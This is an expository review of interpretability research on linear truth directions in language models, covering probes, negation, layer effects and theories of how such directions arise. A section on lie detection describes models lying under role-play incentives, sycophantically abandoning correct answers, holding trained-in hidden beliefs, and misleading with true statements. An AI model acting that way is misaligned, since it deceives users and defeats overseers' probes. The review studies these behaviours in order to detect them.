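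Probes trained on the control set of probable and improbable text are generally bad at telling true statements from false ones. Yet the set's mass-mean direction had an NIE of 0.70 for false statements in the 13B model, nearly as high as that of the direction from cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the effect may come from Spanish translations in particular, where true statements are also much more probable than false ones.

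Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they tested only Llama-2 models. Bürger and colleagues have since partly addressed this limit by finding directions that separate true from false statements in Gemma, Mistral and Llama-3 models. The choice of layer may matter more than the model family. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and three other models. In the Llama model, probes could separate true from false statements about cities in early to middle layers, but could do the same for equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" only in much later layers. Adding an instruction to judge correctness also changed the probes' directions considerably. Marks and Tegmark took their directions from one layer and from text without such an instruction, so a probe trained at another layer or with the instruction might find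 a different direction in the same model.

The other limit is that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from similar properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Li and colleagues' questions are a better test because many of the false answers are popular misconceptions, so a probe that detected only popularity should do badly on them. The probe on the best attention head still reached 83.3% accuracy, but it had trained on misconceptions from the same collection and could have learned what such answers tend to sound like. A cleaner test would train the probe on uncontroversial statements, like those about cities, and then try it on misconceptions.

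## What the truth direction tracks: negation, likelihood and lying

True statements about cities are more probable as text than false ones, they pair names that belong together, such as Paris and France, and the people who make them are usually being honest. A probe trained on such statements could track truth or any of these other properties, and high accuracy on more statements of the same kind would not show which. Researchers have therefore used text in which the usual link between truth and these properties is broken, such as denials and deliberate lies.

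### Probable and improbable text

A language model computes probabilities at every token, so a direction that appears to track truth could instead track how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark built their control set to test this. They had the original LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens, each ending with either the model's most probable token or its 100th most probable. The texts, which include part of a market report on sweaters and a question about installing software, are not factual claims, so a probe trained to tell the two endings apart can learn about probability but not truth.

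They also measured how a statement's truth correlates with the log probability that Llama-2-70B gives it.

| Statements | Correlation of truth with log probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Cities, with "not" | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations, with "not" | −0.89 |

The sign changes because the model still rates France as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the false statement the more probable one. A probe that tracked probability would therefore do well on affirmative statements and badly on negated ones. The probes trained on the control set behaved this way, with accurate results on Spanish translations and worse than chance results on some of the sets in which true statements are less probable. Probes trained on city statements both with and without "not" can't rely on probability, because false statements tend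 to be more probable in the negated half of their training data, yet they still generalize to other topics. Llama-2 therefore encodes something about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

The intervention results are harder to explain. In Llama-2-13B, the control set's mass-mean direction was nearly as good as the cities direction at making false Spanish translations look true, and it closed 54% of the gap in edits meant to make true translations look false. In Llama-2-70B, it closed 68% of the gap when making false translations look true and 27% for the reverse. Marks and Tegmark list this as an open question.

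Their partial explanation, that probable translations are nearly always true, also weakens the test. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish translations, so the test can hardly distinguish an edit that makes a statement look true from one that makes it look probable. Two comparisons still suggest that the model uses truth. In the 13B model, the direction from statements about cities with and without "not" had larger effects than the control direction, even though truth and probability are largely uncorrelated in its training data. In the 70B model, every direction from true and false statements closed at least 89% of the gap when making true translations look false, compared with 27% for the control direction. The published interventions edited only affirmative translations, and editing negated ones would be a decisive test. If the control direction works by making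 a translation look probable, it should push the verdict on a negated translation toward "FALSE", while a truth direction should still push it toward "TRUE".

### Statements containing "not"

Earlier probes had already shown a serious weakness with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's nonlinear classifiers for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers, then tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in percent at three late layers, where guessing would score about 50.

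| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts | Other topics, affirmative | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Science facts with "not" | Other topics, affirmative | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Science facts with "not" | All topics, affirmative, plus companies with "not" | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | Other topics, affirmative | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
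| Companies with "not" | Other topics, affirmative | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Companies with "not" | All topics, affirmative, plus science facts with "not" | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

A probe that detected no useful signal in negated sentences would score near 50%, so a probe that scores 37% must have detected a property that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Adding several hundred labeled negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated sentences about science to only 53–60%, even though the probe had also trained on the affirmative versions of the test sentences.

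Marks and Tegmark suggested that the property might be close association. Suppose the model has one feature for truth and another for association, which is active whenever a sentence pairs names like "Beijing" and "China". In affirmative statements the two features agree. In "The city of Beijing is not in China", association is high but the statement is false. The principal components should then depend on which feature varies more. If association dominates, true and false statements should separate in opposite directions in the affirmative and negated sets. If truth dominates, they should separate in the same direction. If both features are strong, the directions for the two sets should be roughly at right angles.

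All three patterns appear in Llama-2-13B, at different depths. In its early layers, the direction from false to true statements about cities reverses when the statements contain "not". The two directions are at right angles around layer 12 and align in later layers.

### Two directions instead of one

Bürger and colleagues turned this kind of account into a formula. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the statement's activation as

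a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements of the same topic and polarity, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction that points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Least squares gives both directions at once. The product τp is +1 for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences with "Japan", so for such statements t_P corresponds to the "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed.

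A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the sum t_A = t_G + t_P, because p is always +1 in its training data. The next table shows this probe's scores for four sentences when t_G and t_P are at right angles and t_G has length 1. Each score is the dot product of t_A with the sentence's activation after subtracting μ.

| Statement | τ | p | Score if t_P has length 1 | Score if t_P has length 1.5 |
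|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | 2 | 3.25 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −2 | −3.25 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.25 |

With equal lengths, the probe can't separate the negated statements at all. With a longer t_P, it separates them perfectly but calls the true one false, which is how accuracy can fall below 50%. The angle between the affirmative direction t_G + t_P and the negated direction t_G − t_P also follows from the lengths. Its cosine is

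(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²)

This is near −1 when t_P is much longer than t_G, 0 when they are equally long, and near 1 when t_G is much longer. These three cases match the three patterns in Llama-2-13B.

Bürger and colleagues fitted the directions to activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements combined. On topics left out of the fit, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

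To test whether two directions are enough, the researchers averaged the activations of the true and false statements separately in each set, then computed the principal components of these averages. Two components accounted for over 60% of the variance and matched t_G and t_P with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. Adding statements with "and" or "or" and German translations produced no important third component. However, averaging removes most other variation, and in the raw activations the same two components account for only about 10% of the variance.

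Bürger and colleagues also removed both directions from the activations and trained a new probe. It could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics unless its training data included statements with "and". They conclude that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

Some kinds of true and false statements separate along only one of these two directions, which is why Bürger and colleagues preferred t_G and t_P to one truth direction for affirmative sentences and another for negated ones. For example, statements like "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" and their counterparts with "smaller" separate along t_G but not along t_P, so the model doesn't seem to handle "smaller" as a negated form of "larger".

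### How the direction changes with depth

Poulis and colleagues compared the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the balance between the two directions shifts across layers. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities separated true from false held-out statements almost perfectly from layer 4 on. On the negated versions, its AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

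At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more and t_P's share was shrinking. If t_P and t_G are at right angles, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, and the formula above gives a cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions of about −0.58 at layer 7 (an angle of about 126 degrees) and 0 at layer 12 (90 degrees). Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property.

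They also interpret the early reversal as a sign that early probes capture surface features such as polarity, which seems too strong. Every sentence in the affirmative set has the same polarity, so polarity cannot help a probe distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia". A probe that succeeds on held-out cities at layer 4 must use some information about which city goes with which country. This association is less abstract than truth, but it is not a property of the wording alone. The early layers therefore seem to retrieve the fact but not yet combine it with "not".

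These results cannot explain why the classifiers for the older LLaMA model failed even in its last layers. The model may have been worse at handling negation, or the nonlinear probes may have fitted patterns specific to their training sentences.

### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues tested affirmative and negated statements about cities, as well as pairs of statements joined by "and". They also tested equations with one, two or three operations and statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. The truth of the equations and counting statements became decodable only in late layers.

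Counting over two cities was an exception, since the model can check the two facts separately. Probes trained on that task reached an AUROC of about 1.0. The score dropped with three cities and was about 0.8 with five. A probe trained on two-city statements scored only 0.57 on five-city statements, while one trained on five-city statements scored 0.82. So the activations contain some information about whether the longer counts are right, but the direction learned from two-city statements misses most of it.

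A probe trained on one-operation equations did well on new equations of the same kind, but much worse on equations with two operations and worse again on those with three. It transferred surprisingly well to statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25 across affirmative, negated and joined statements. A direction shared by "37 + 15 = 52" and "Paris is not in Australia" can hardly be a direction for close association between names, so this is some of the best evidence for a general truth direction in the later layers.

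The reason probes fail on harder tasks is less clear. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so a probe may fail on three-operation equations because the model has not worked out the result by the last token. Harder statements are also longer, so length could contribute to the failures. In 2025, Bao and colleagues found that truth directions still work after simple logical changes to a sentence but transfer less well to broad question collections. Poulis and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains part of that gap, though ambiguous questions or unfamiliar subjects could also contribute. They also describe a 2025 study by Haller and colleagues, which corrupted the input statements instead of making them harder and also found truth probes more fragile than earlier work had assumed.

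The limit on counting also appeared in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and in the versions of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. In all three models, probes transferred well among affirmative, negated and joined statements about cities. A model with about 2 billion parameters can therefore have a linearly decodable truth direction that also works on negated statements.

### What an instruction changes

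Most of these probes used a bare statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, the probe directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those from bare statements. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. In the Llama models, transfer from arithmetic to simple facts improved, and the average AUROC of the one-operation probe rose from 0.96 to 1.0. In the Gemma models, the improvement was clearer for probes trained on counting.

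Part of this change probably comes from where the experimenters read the activation. In the instructed prompt, they read it at the last token, which belongs to "Answer:". Activations there already encode the verdict, as Marks and Tegmark's patching showed for a similar prompt. The control experiments support this explanation. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the probe again used the statement's own period, and the directions closely matched those from bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Green table running bright", the directions also changed, though less than with a real instruction.

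In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made a different objection to the usual setup. A two-class probe must label every statement true or false, even when the model has no information about it. As Poulis and colleagues describe the study, it uses more than two classes and activations from many tokens.

### Truth and belief

Detecting a lie requires knowing what the speaker believes, and a truth probe may not measure that even if it passes every test on factual statements. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on negation partly for this reason. In formal theories of belief, confidence in a statement constrains confidence in its denial, so a probe that rates both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true isn't measuring anything that behaves like belief.

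Their conceptual objection would still apply even if a probe handled "not" perfectly. A probe trained on labeled examples learns whatever separates them, and in any finite set of examples truth coincides with other properties. Adding more kinds of sentence can rule out some of these properties but never all of them. For example, Marks and Tegmark's statements don't rule out the possibility that a probe tracks common belief instead of truth.

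If a model has learned a false claim from its training text, a probe for the model's beliefs should rate the claim as true, but that rating counts as an error when the claim is labeled false. Marks and Tegmark avoid this problem by using easy statements, which the model is unlikely to be mistaken about. Their results therefore can't show whether the direction tracks the facts or the model's beliefs about them.

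Other ways to find out what a model believes have problems too. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model's reports about itself may be unreliable, and that its behavior consists only of text. We can infer that a person who keeps investing in the stock market expects it to rise, but a language model gives us no comparable evidence. Asking a model a question also changes the context it responds to, so we can't measure its opinion independently of the question.

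This doesn't imply that language models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject the arguments they consider for that conclusion, because a system trained for another goal may need to track the truth to achieve it. They think whether language models do so is mostly an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise reject two arguments that models cannot represent the world: that they only learn to predict words, and that memorization and shallow shortcuts explain everything they do. The dispute over probes is therefore about measurement, since someone can accept that a model has beliefs and still doubt that a given probe has found them.

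### Detecting lies

Bürger and colleagues tested whether probes trained on simple facts could detect lies that the model itself produced. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 26 role-playing scenarios, each in a version with a reason to lie and a version without. In one scenario, an estate agent who must meet a sales target is asked about a house with hidden termites. They generated 208 replies and sorted them by hand, which left 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. Their own classifier uses both t_G and a separate direction for polarity, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds.

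| Probe | Accuracy on clear replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues' classifier | 93.8 |
| Mass-mean | 90.5 |
| Logistic regression | 79 |
| CCS | 73 |

These results show that the direction follows more than memorized facts, since only the prompt determines whether the house has termites. But on the 18 ambiguous lies, such as an agent's claim that there was a minor problem a year ago, the best classifier in the table was only 59% accurate. The model also nearly always lied when it had a reason to, so a probe could have detected the reason instead of the lie. The classifier labeled an average of 82% of the honest replies from scenarios with an incentive to lie as truthful, but there were only six such replies, too few to settle this.

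Later tests used lies less similar to false statements of fact. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: truths by definition, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgments. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four, but did little better than chance on two new kinds of lie (AUROC about 0.55).

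One kind is sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again in prompts where a user claimed expertise and stated an answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. For the honest comparison, they kept the same question and user but had the user state the model's original answer. A probe trained on these pairs was nearly perfect on new ones. However, the probe may detect disagreement rather than dishonesty, because the user disagrees with the model's original answer in every lie and agrees with it in every honest reply. Cases in which the user disagrees and the model keeps its answer would separate the two.

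Ying and colleagues tested the other kind, which they call expectation-inverted lying, by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labeled true statements as the lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked factual truth would have an AUROC near 0, and a probe that tracked whether the model meets expectations would have one near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably. The instruction to pretend apparently disrupts the truth direction itself. Ying and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Long and colleagues in which probes tracked the instructed output rather than the facts.

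Further training may have widened the gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods. Probes trained on factual, fictional and logical truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, which had only been pretrained, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison doesn't test that explanation, because nobody changed the representation to see whether sycophancy also changed. In two Qwen models, the same difference appeared only when the probes had a stronger penalty on their weights.

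Lying is harder to detect in models trained to lie than in models told to lie. Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on prompted lying in 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters in *Did you lie?*. Two of the detectors were activation probes, one used the model's output probabilities, and one was a judge that read the model's written reasoning. All four worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The probes and the probability-based detector became much less accurate. The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study had selected beliefs that were readable in the models' written reasoning.

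In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably mislead with statements that are not false. Even a probe that measured truth perfectly would miss this deception.

### One direction or a range

Ying and colleagues propose that models have many truth directions, some shared by almost every kind of truth and others specific to one kind. As part of their evidence, they trained a single probe on all their datasets, and it did well on all of them, including both new kinds of lie. They argue that a probe may therefore transfer poorly between two datasets because it failed to find a general direction, even though one exists.

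A probe trained jointly on several kinds of truth can work on all of them even if the model has no direction that they share. For example, if factual truth lies along (1, 0) and honesty toward a mistaken user along (0, 1), a probe with the weights (1, 1) separates both kinds of example. Ying and colleagues mention this possibility. They extracted several such probe directions at right angles to one another, but that would also be possible if the model had several specific directions for each kind of truth. Transfer from one kind to another is stronger evidence of a shared direction, because the probe was not trained on the second kind. By that standard, the model shares a direction among definitions, facts, logic and fiction, but the evidence for one that also covers sycophancy is weak.

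Low similarity between probe directions is also poor evidence for separate truths. In these activations, nearly all the variance lies along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and the probe's weights on the rest hardly affect its output. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Two probes can classify almost every statement alike even when their ordinary cosine is close to −1. For example, probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92. If the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second only 0.001, weighting each coordinate by its variance raises the cosine to 0.95. The weighted cosine predicted transfer between datasets with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary one. This close fit is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine equals the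 correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. But it shows that the low ordinary cosines in other studies, including those between instructed and bare prompts, may exaggerate how different the directions are.

Erasing directions gave more direct evidence of a range. When Ying and colleagues removed everything that a linear probe could use to recognize one kind of truth, retrained probes still worked perfectly on the kinds they had trained on, but they fell to chance on the erased kind and transferred to only some of the others. A single truth direction cannot explain this pattern, because erasing it for one kind would erase it for every kind. Nor can completely separate directions, because probes transferred well before the erasure.

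The intervention results also count against the idea that a single direction controls the model's output. Ying and colleagues added directions to layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain increased the difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, the domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%, and the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The effects were larger when the correct answer was already much more likely than the wrong one, and minimal when the wrong answer was more likely. Without a random direction for comparison, such small changes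 are weak evidence for either type of direction.

Marks and Tegmark's edits had much larger effects, but they changed whether the model judged a statement in the prompt to be true, not its own answer to a question. Li and colleagues made LLaMA-7B's answers more truthful, but they learned the directions from the same collection of questions they used for testing. The evidence so far therefore supports a shared direction for judging simple factual statements in the middle and later layers, but does not show that the same direction controls whether a model answers truthfully.

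## Why training on text would produce linear directions

The directions that probes find may come from the statistics of text, even though next-token prediction doesn't directly reward a model for arranging cities by latitude or separating true statements from false ones. Words for nearby places and dates appear together more often, so a model that learns which words go together may also learn a rough map and timeline. Co-occurrence explains truth directions less well, because a false sentence can consist of the same words as a true one. But tracking truth may help a model predict text, since a text that contains one false claim is more likely to contain another.

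### Maps and timelines from word counts

Barenholtz's fixed word vectors located places less accurately than Llama-2's activations, but still captured a good deal of geography. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out mathematically why this happens. They begin with a score for each pair of words i and j:

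M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)]

P_ij is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. The score is 0 for pairs that appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 for pairs that appear together three times as often, and never more than 2. Training word vectors with a method such as word2vec brings the dot product of any two words' vectors close to the score for that pair.

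Karkada and colleagues then assume that the score of two dates depends only on the time between them, a property they call translation symmetry. Suppose the score is 2 for a year with itself, 1 for years half a century apart and 0 for years a century apart. These scores determine the vectors for 1900, 1950 and 2000, apart from rotations and reflections. After subtracting their average, the vectors have these principal components:

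| Year | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −1 | 1/3 |
| 1950 | 0 | −2/3 |
| 2000 | 1 | 1/3 |

The first component is a timeline from which a linear probe can recover all three years exactly. The second component bends this line into an arc. The method did not receive the years as numbers, so their order comes entirely from how often the words appear together.

More years give more components. Each component is a wave that rises and falls more often over the period than the one before, and has a smaller amplitude. December is as close to January as to November, so the first two components for months are a cosine and a sine, and the months form a circle. For places, the waves run across a map, and the places form a curved sheet. One assumption therefore accounts for the curve of years, the curved sheet of US places and the circles that Engels and colleagues found.

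It also explains why linear probes work on curves. A probe can add up the waves to approximate a straight line, and the approximation improves with each added component. Karkada and colleagues prove that with r components, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r for dates and 1/√r for places, so halving it takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that R² kept improving as they gave their probes more components.

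To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues built word vectors for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, using 2.7 billion tokens of text. The scores for pairs of months or years fell roughly exponentially with the time between them, and the vectors formed the predicted circle for months and open curve for years. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that the symmetry breaks.

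The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months together. When the researchers reset every month-month score to 0, as if the months were unrelated, vectors with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle and in the right order. The missing information comes from other words, many of which are seasonal. "Ski", for example, appears more with "December" than with "August". Vectors computed from just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words also recovered the circle, but vectors computed from the months and the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not. This makes the explanation more plausible for large models, because the circle doesn't require a model to learn a few pair frequencies precisely.

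### From word vectors to transformers

A transformer learns more than pair frequencies, so the proofs for word vectors do not directly apply to it. Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with Google's Gemma 2 2B and found similar shapes for months, years and the 48 contiguous US states. The agreement for states is qualitative. The largest components vary slowly across the map, as they would if only distance mattered, but the researchers had to leave out the largest one of all, which tracked whether a state's name has two tokens. The form of the words also affected the activations for years, which were similar for years that share their last digits because Gemma splits numbers into digits.

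In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026), Im, Oh and colleagues show how such statistics can enter a transformer's weights. They analyzed a transformer with attention but no MLPs, starting from very small random weights, and approximated the first steps of training on ordinary text. Early on, each weight matrix stays close to a combination of three tables computed from the text. The first records which tokens directly follow which others. The second measures how interchangeable two tokens are, judged by the tokens that precede them. The third records which tokens appear earlier in the context of which others, and is close to the co-occurrence counts behind word vectors. In their experiments, the match lasted beyond the early stage that the proofs cover. However, they studied associations between tokens, not latitude or time, so it remains an inference that these tables lead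 to a map inside a large transformer.

Translation symmetry also can't fully explain the world map. If only distance mattered, a French town on the German border would be as closely associated with a nearby German town as with an equally distant French one. But Barenholtz found that country membership accounted for nearly all of Llama-2-7B's score on world places. Karkada and colleagues tested geography only within the United States, where national borders play no part.

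These results strengthen Barenholtz's case that decodable coordinates alone do not establish a "world model". But the word counts still produce an arrangement that reflects geography, because people write about nearby places together. Co-occurrence explains where this arrangement comes from, but not whether a model uses it. It also can't explain the Othello model's linear board representation, which includes the results of flips that the model has to compute from the order of the moves.

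### Frequent facts

Co-occurrence may also determine which relations a model represents linearly. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study of two open models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which Merullo and colleagues tested whether a single linear function, Wh + b, could turn the activation for a subject into the activation for the matching object, such as "France" into "Paris". This worked for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training data, such as country and capital, but failed for those whose pairs appear together less often, such as company and chief executive. Earlier work had found the same contrast between these two relations, even though the models had learned both well.

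This kind of linearity differs from a latitude direction, because W is a matrix that maps one activation to another. Lee and colleagues also note that the link with frequency is so far only a correlation. The two examples differ in other ways too, for example because companies replace their chief executives every few years while countries rarely move their capitals. Changing the frequencies in the training data and retraining a model would show whether frequency itself matters.

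### What next-token prediction rewards

Other theories trace linearity to how models convert activations into probabilities. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues treat each token as a combination of binary concepts, such as royal or not royal, and male or female. A context determines some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, the next word after "The ruler of a kingdom is a" is royal but could be male ("king") or female ("queen").

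Let f be the model's final vector for a context and g(king) the fixed vector for the token "king". Because the softmax exponentiates dot products,

ln[P(king)/P(queen)] = f · (g(king) − g(queen))

Suppose that each male word is three times as likely as its female counterpart whenever the context leaves gender open. The left side is then ln 3, or about 1.10, for the pair "king" and "queen" and also for "man" and "woman". The differences g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) therefore have the same dot product with every such f. They can differ only in directions orthogonal to all these f, so a single direction represents gender within the space that these f span. The assumption is strict, because in real text the odds that a word is male vary a good deal between contexts.

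Jiang and colleagues therefore add a second argument, for contexts that do determine gender. In those contexts the wrong word should have zero probability, which a softmax can approach but never reach. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, keeps getting closer by lengthening the difference between the two word vectors. As the difference grows, its direction approaches the one that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the contexts, so "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" approach the same direction. The proof holds the context vectors fixed and considers only this part of the training problem.

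Jiang and colleagues also found linear representations in simulations where the relations between concepts were random and the odds did not match. This suggests that training itself favors linearity, apart from any special properties of language.

The theory doesn't cover the probes for truth and place. As Lee and colleagues point out, it applies only to the last layer, just before the model scores the next token, while probes usually work best in the middle layers. Nobody has explained this difference. The concepts in the theory are also properties of the next token, and a city's latitude rarely determines which token comes next.

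### A hidden variable that helps prediction

Co-occurrence between words could explain the direction that tracks how closely words are associated, which causes truth probes to make errors on sentences with "not". It could not explain a direction that represents truth the same way in affirmative and negated statements.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most texts to go on to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that recognizes the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

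They checked the hypothesis on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled each mention of an event by whether it happened. Of the 71,274 mentions labeled with certainty, 2.09% were false. If false mentions were independent, the probability that two mentions from the same article were both false would be 0.00044. The observed rate was 0.0009, about twice as high. Finding one false event in an article raises the chance that another is false from about 2% to about 4%.

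The effect is real but small, and it may not measure falsehood. Such labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so "The minister did not resign" contains a certain-false event even when the sentence is true. The check may therefore show only that articles differ in how often they report things that did not happen. It provides little evidence about whether writers who make one false claim tend to make others, as the hypothesis assumes.

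### How much a model gains

Ravfogel and colleagues made artificial data to study the hypothesis without such complications. Each example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. A true example could be "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the list of attributes. A model that has memorized the facts can therefore use the first pair to predict whether the second attribute will be correct.

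Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are n possible attributes, where n is large. A model that ignores the first pair should give the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.8 and spread the remaining 0.2 over all n. Its loss, in bits, is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 on true examples and log₂(n/0.2) = log₂ n + 2.32 on false ones. If the model knows whether the example is true, its loss is 0 on true examples and log₂ n on false ones. On average it saves 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. In general, the saving is the binary entropy of ρ,

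H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

| Share of true examples (ρ) | Bits saved on a true example | Bits saved on a false example | Average saving, H₂(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

The average reduction in loss is largest when true and false examples are equally common. At ρ = 0.99 it is small because false examples are rare, although a model that doesn't detect them has a high loss on each one.

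The most important assumption here is that the "true" attribute in this data is the one that most often follows the subject. If most of the training text repeated a misconception, the misconception would count as true, and someone who corrected it would count as unreliable. A truth direction that arose this way would track agreement with the rest of the training data, not the facts.

In the data, the two attributes of an example are also either both correct or both random, so a direction for "this statement is true" would be indistinguishable from one for "this source is reliable". False claims in the real world are seldom random. For example, people who get a capital wrong usually name another city in the same country.

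In an earlier proposal, Joshi and colleagues assumed that reliable and unreliable sources use different words. The artificial data contain no such clues, so a model can learn to separate true from false examples only by comparing them with facts it has memorized.

### How a one-layer model detects a false pair

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLP, in which each position gives equal attention to itself and everything before it. Each token starts with its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and each possible prediction has its own direction too. After training, the attention layer does four things:

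| Token read | Adds | Subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| A subject, such as "France" | A prediction of its attribute, "Paris" | The subject's own direction, "France" |
| An attribute, such as "Paris" | The direction of its subject, "France" | A prediction of the attribute itself, "Paris" |

When the model reads "France" and then "Paris", everything cancels. When it reads "France" and then "Rome", the remainder is a prediction of "Paris" minus a prediction of "Rome", plus "Italy" minus "France". If each of the four parts has length 1, the remainder has length 2. In effect, the model compares the attribute it predicted with the one it read, and a mismatch leaves a longer vector.

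At the position of the attribute, the residual stream also contains the attribute's own direction and a marker for the position, each of length 1. The layer adds half of the remainder, because it averages over two tokens. The vector's length is therefore √2 for the true pair and √3 for the false one. The model then normalizes the vector by dividing it by its length, which leaves the position marker with a strength of 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false one. A linear probe can separate the two by checking whether this component is above or below 0.64.

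The same steps change the model's confidence in the second attribute. If all the layer's coefficients are 1, "British" gets a score of 0.27 after a true first pair, and every other attribute gets 0. After "France" and "Rome", "British" and "Paris" both get 0.24, because the prediction of "Paris" did not cancel. One of the paper's theorems generalizes this result. The correct attribute has the highest score after a true pair but only ties for the highest after a false one.

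Another theorem states that without normalization, no linear probe could separate true from false pairs at the first attribute. Before normalization, the activation is the sum of one part from the subject and one from the attribute. The activations for France–Paris and Italy–Rome therefore have the same sum as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris. A linear probe would have to give the first two high scores and the last two low ones, which is impossible if the sums are equal. Normalization divides each activation by its length, which makes the separation possible because the length depends on the particular pairing of subject and attribute.

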